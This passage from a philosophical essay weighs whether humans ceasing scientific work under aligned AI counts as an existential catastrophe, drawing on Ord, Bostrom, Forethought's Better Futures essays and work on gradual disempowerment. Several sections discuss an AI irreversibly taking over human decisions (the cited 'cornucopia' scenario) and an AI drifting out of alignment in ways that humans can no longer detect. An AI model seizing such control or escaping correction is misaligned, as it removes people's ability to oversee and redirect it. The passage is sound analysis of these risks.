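Ord and Bostrom also define "humanity" differently. *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes Ord as saying that he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. He would also include any new kinds of moral agents that humans create. Bostrom would include any being that can develop language, science, technology and culture. A brilliant research machine with no grasp of right and wrong would be part of humanity for Bostrom but not for Ord. On Ord's definition, its discoveries would fulfil humanity's potential only through what they did for people or other moral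 agents.

Ord divides dystopias according to how many of the inhabitants want them. Only some people want an *enforced dystopia*, such as the one in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Nobody wants an *undesired dystopia*, but nobody can escape it alone. *Dystopia* uses an example from the writer Scott Alexander in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must help to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Everyone hates the system but obeys because the others would kill them if they didn't.

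Retirement could happen in a similar but much milder way. Everyone might want there to be human scientists but prefer that someone else do the ten years of training. An aligned AI could help by organizing an agreement to share the work or pay for it.

In a *desired dystopia*, most of the inhabitants want the world they have. The entry's example is again a civilization of unconscious machines, which might insist that their lives were worth living. Retirement and exclusion could both be popular, but to be dystopias they would also have to be locked in and have lost nearly all their value. A world of healthy people who love their friends and make music has far more value than one where nobody feels anything.

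### Has unused potential been destroyed?

On Cremer and Kemp's reading, Ord treats humanity's potential as the whole set of futures open to it. Retirement would leave that potential intact under that definition, because people don't remove a future from the set by declining to choose it, just as a town doesn't lose its library when residents never visit.

Other definitions give a different answer. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* discusses whether to define a catastrophe by lost potential or by lost *expected value*, which weights the value of each possible future by its probability. Suppose a future with human science is worth 100 and one without it is worth 90. If retirement reduces the chance that human science survives from 80% to 1%, expected value falls from 98 to 90.1, a loss of about 8%. If the future without human science is worth only 10, the same change cuts expected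 value from 82 to 10.9, a loss of 87%. In both cases, the best future people could still reach is worth 100, so retirement destroys no potential.

The definition based on expected value better reflects what will probably happen, but under it people's free choices can count as disasters. If a generation understands what research is like and prefers to do other things, it seems odd to call that a catastrophe. But the definition based on potential can exclude disasters, because potential remains intact even if the chance of fulfilling it is one in a billion.

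Later generations also have to be free to make this choice. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, warns that people could engineer their own preferences and their children's so that everyone is very satisfied with mediocre circumstances. If a retired generation asked the AI to raise children who never wondered about anything, the result would be closer to exclusion than to retirement, because the children would be unable to want knowledge even though it was still available to them.

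### Adding and multiplying

How much of the future's value would go with human inquiry? Let *I* be the amount of human inquiry compared with the best possible future, and *R* how well everything else goes, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If value adds up and inquiry makes up a tenth of it, then

Value = 0.9 × R + 0.1 × I

If the goods multiply instead, then

Value = R × I

The product treats inquiry as just as important as everything else combined. A weighted product keeps the idea that the goods depend on each other but gives inquiry only a tenth of the weight:

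Value = R^0.9 × I^0.1

The table shows what is left when everything else goes perfectly, so that R = 1.

| Human inquiry left | Sum | Product | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 50% | 93% |
| 10% | 91% | 10% | 79% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 90.01% | 0.1% | 50% |
| None | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Under the weighted product, the future would lose half its value only if people lost 99.9% of their inquiry. On that view, a few enthusiasts, or people's ordinary curiosity about their gardens and children, could be enough to make the future good rather than catastrophic.

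Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay is part of *Better Futures*, a 2025 series from the research organization Forethought. Forethought calls a future *near-best* if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one, and *mostly-great* if it has at least half. By the sum, a future that lacks only human inquiry is just barely near-best.

The essay suggests, however, that value may work more like a product. In its toy model, value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A future better than 99.9% of the others is worth about 0.48, or about 15 times as much.

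Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate why goods might multiply by describing someone whose life goes well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression, which can spoil much of the rest. This is plausible for pain but less so for research, which most happy people have never done. Freedom is a more plausible multiplying factor, which is a reason to think exclusion would be much worse than retirement, even though people do equally little science in both.

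*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never give a negative number, although people could easily create a future worse than nothing. The product therefore cannot represent a world full of suffering, and it gives a pleasant world without scientists almost the same score as a world barely worth living in.

If the product is right, futures in which human science continues can also fall far short of what is possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a *common-sense utopia* of a hundred billion people who are happy, free and at peace, with science still advancing. They conclude that even this would fall far short on most plausible moral views. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because about 20 billion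 galaxies are within reach. On such a view, whether people do their own research matters very little compared with how many galaxies they or their machines put to good use.

A future with only a tiny fraction of the best possible value can still contain a lot of value. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse cautions against imagining such futures as barren or hollow, since our own world with all the pain removed might be only a tiny fraction as good as the best future. By that standard, nearly every future anyone has hoped for would be dismally flawed, with or without human scientists, so we would learn little about science in particular from that label.

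A loss can also matter a great deal without being existential. By Bostrom's low estimate of 10^16 future lives, losing a tenth of the future's value would be comparable to losing 10^15 lives. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, a 2026 paper by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, opposes the assumption that futures are either nearly perfect or nearly worthless, partly because different groups may divide the future's resources among themselves. If some communities kept doing science while others retired, even the product, applied to each community separately, would leave much of the value in place.

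### Can people stay in charge of what they don't understand?

These sums assume that nothing else changes when human inquiry ends. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that. They think people could permanently lose influence over institutions that no longer need them. If they are right, retirement may not last, because people who no longer understand the machines' work may eventually be unable to take it back.

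A government that gets its revenue and its inventions from machines has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues cite *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and so can ignore their people more. Citizens who don't understand the science behind a decision also can't judge the decision for themselves. They could ask an AI to review it, but then they would depend on that AI as well.

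Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to get food or land because machines can use the same resources more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of potential, since people could no longer direct the economy toward ends they chose. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which use modern tools to make more elaborate art than before but have little influence over the countries around them. Human science might survive in a similar way, as a lively pastime for people who have no say in what the machines investigate.

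The usual safeguards might not help, because people who ask the state to protect them from an economy that no longer needs them become dependent on a state that no longer needs them either.

How much of this argument still applies to an aligned AI depends on whom the AI serves. If each system faithfully serves its own user, a university's AI wins grants, a funder's AI gets the most results per dollar, and neither is responsible for ensuring that people can still judge the results. A university that insists on slow human judgment loses money to one that doesn't. Rivalry between people causes the problem here, so making each AI more faithful to its user wouldn't solve it and might make it worse.

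An AI that serves people collectively, by contrast, could warn them early, explain what they were giving up and help rivals agree on limits. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. People with a collectively aligned AI could choose to interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that countries that slow down may fall behind others, and that growing wealth may hide the loss of power until it is too late. These problems are serious when many AI systems compete, but much less so if a single AI, or a group of cooperating ones, does what humanity as a whole wants.

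Some economists even treat a permanent loss of control as the best outcome. The most favourable scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) is "cornucopia", in which a benevolent AI irreversibly takes over decisions and maximizes people's well-being in the long run. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably call this disempowerment. The disagreement is about whether control matters for its own sake or only as a way to get good results. If the AI does direct resources toward what people want, most of the practical loss disappears, but people still no longer direct those resources themselves.

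But Growiec and Prettner add that people would have to get the AI's goals right before the takeover, since they couldn't interfere afterward, and that humanity doesn't know its own goals exactly. A retired society would also have trouble noticing if something went wrong later. Suppose an aligned system has a one-in-a-thousand chance per century of developing a serious fault that only knowledgeable people could detect. Over 100,000 years, the chance of at least one such fault is 63%. To rule out this danger, we would have to assume that the AI is certain to stay aligned, which is a much stronger assumption than that it is aligned today.

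For science, Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to produce work that people can understand well enough to explore the subject on their own. That would move a society from retirement toward guidance. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment as a whole, and that people are tempted to get around limits on AI.

### Keeping the ability to recognize a good future

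Control is of little use to people who don't know what to aim for. Our present ideas about value may be confused, so Bostrom wants humanity to preserve and improve its ability to recognize value. He also wants humanity to gain far better judgment, coordination and technology without corrupting its values.

Guidance could provide all of this. Retirement would provide the technology and perhaps the coordination, but it would provide better judgment only if the AI's judgment counts as humanity's own. It may count under Bostrom's broad definition of humanity. But an aligned AI takes its direction from what people want, so it would have less and less direction if people's wishes narrowed over the generations.

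This matters more if good futures are rare. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the *Better Futures* series, says that a small target can still be easy to hit if somebody aims at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. If only a few possible futures are close to the best, someone has to be able to recognize them.

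This person may not need to be a scientist. Someone who can't design an experiment may still be an excellent judge of what is fair or kind. To choose between futures, people need to understand what each would be like to live in, which takes some science and a good deal of history, literature and experience. Bostrom's argument therefore favors guidance over retirement, but it gives people only a weak reason to keep doing laboratory work.

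### The case against measuring potential

Cremer and Kemp reject the measure that all these classifications depend on. They point out that definitions based on potential don't specify how severe a loss has to be, or how likely it must be to last forever. It's unclear, for example, whether losing a tenth of the future's value would be enough, or 37%, or half. Bostrom gives some guidance by saying that a flawed realization leaves only "a small part" of the value. That rules out a loss of a tenth, and probably one of 37%, but a loss of 80% might or might not qualify.

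Cremer and Kemp also think the definitions depend on values that few people share, above all the idea that a good future needs the greatest possible technology and as many happy beings as possible. Bostrom puts a nuclear war that kills everyone in the same category of disaster as a billion years of fair, sustainable life without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp suspect that many people would find this absurd. If they are right, those people might accept a ban on discovery, as long as enforcing it didn't require a tyranny.

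Ord hopes to avoid such disputes by making humanity safe first and deciding what its potential is afterwards, in a long period of collective reflection. Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can tell what threatens humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is. For example, someone who thinks people are at their best when making discoveries would see retirement as a threat, while someone who thinks they are at their best with family and friends may see it as the goal of all the earlier work.

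Cremer and Kemp would separate the study of extinction and large disasters from the ethics of what kind of society is good. Breakdown would clearly belong to the first subject, since it could kill enormous numbers of people whatever one thinks about potential. Retirement and exclusion would belong mostly to the second, where Cremer and Kemp want public deliberation instead of decisions by a few experts. As a start, they suggest identifying dystopias that most theories of value would reject.

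This would make the disagreements easier to see, but it wouldn't settle them. Exclusion kills nobody, so a field that counted only deaths would ignore it, even if most people would hate to live under it. Public deliberation also works best when people know what they would be giving up. Citizens today can ask working scientists what research is like and why they do it, but two centuries after humans retired from research, people could learn this only from old books and the AI.
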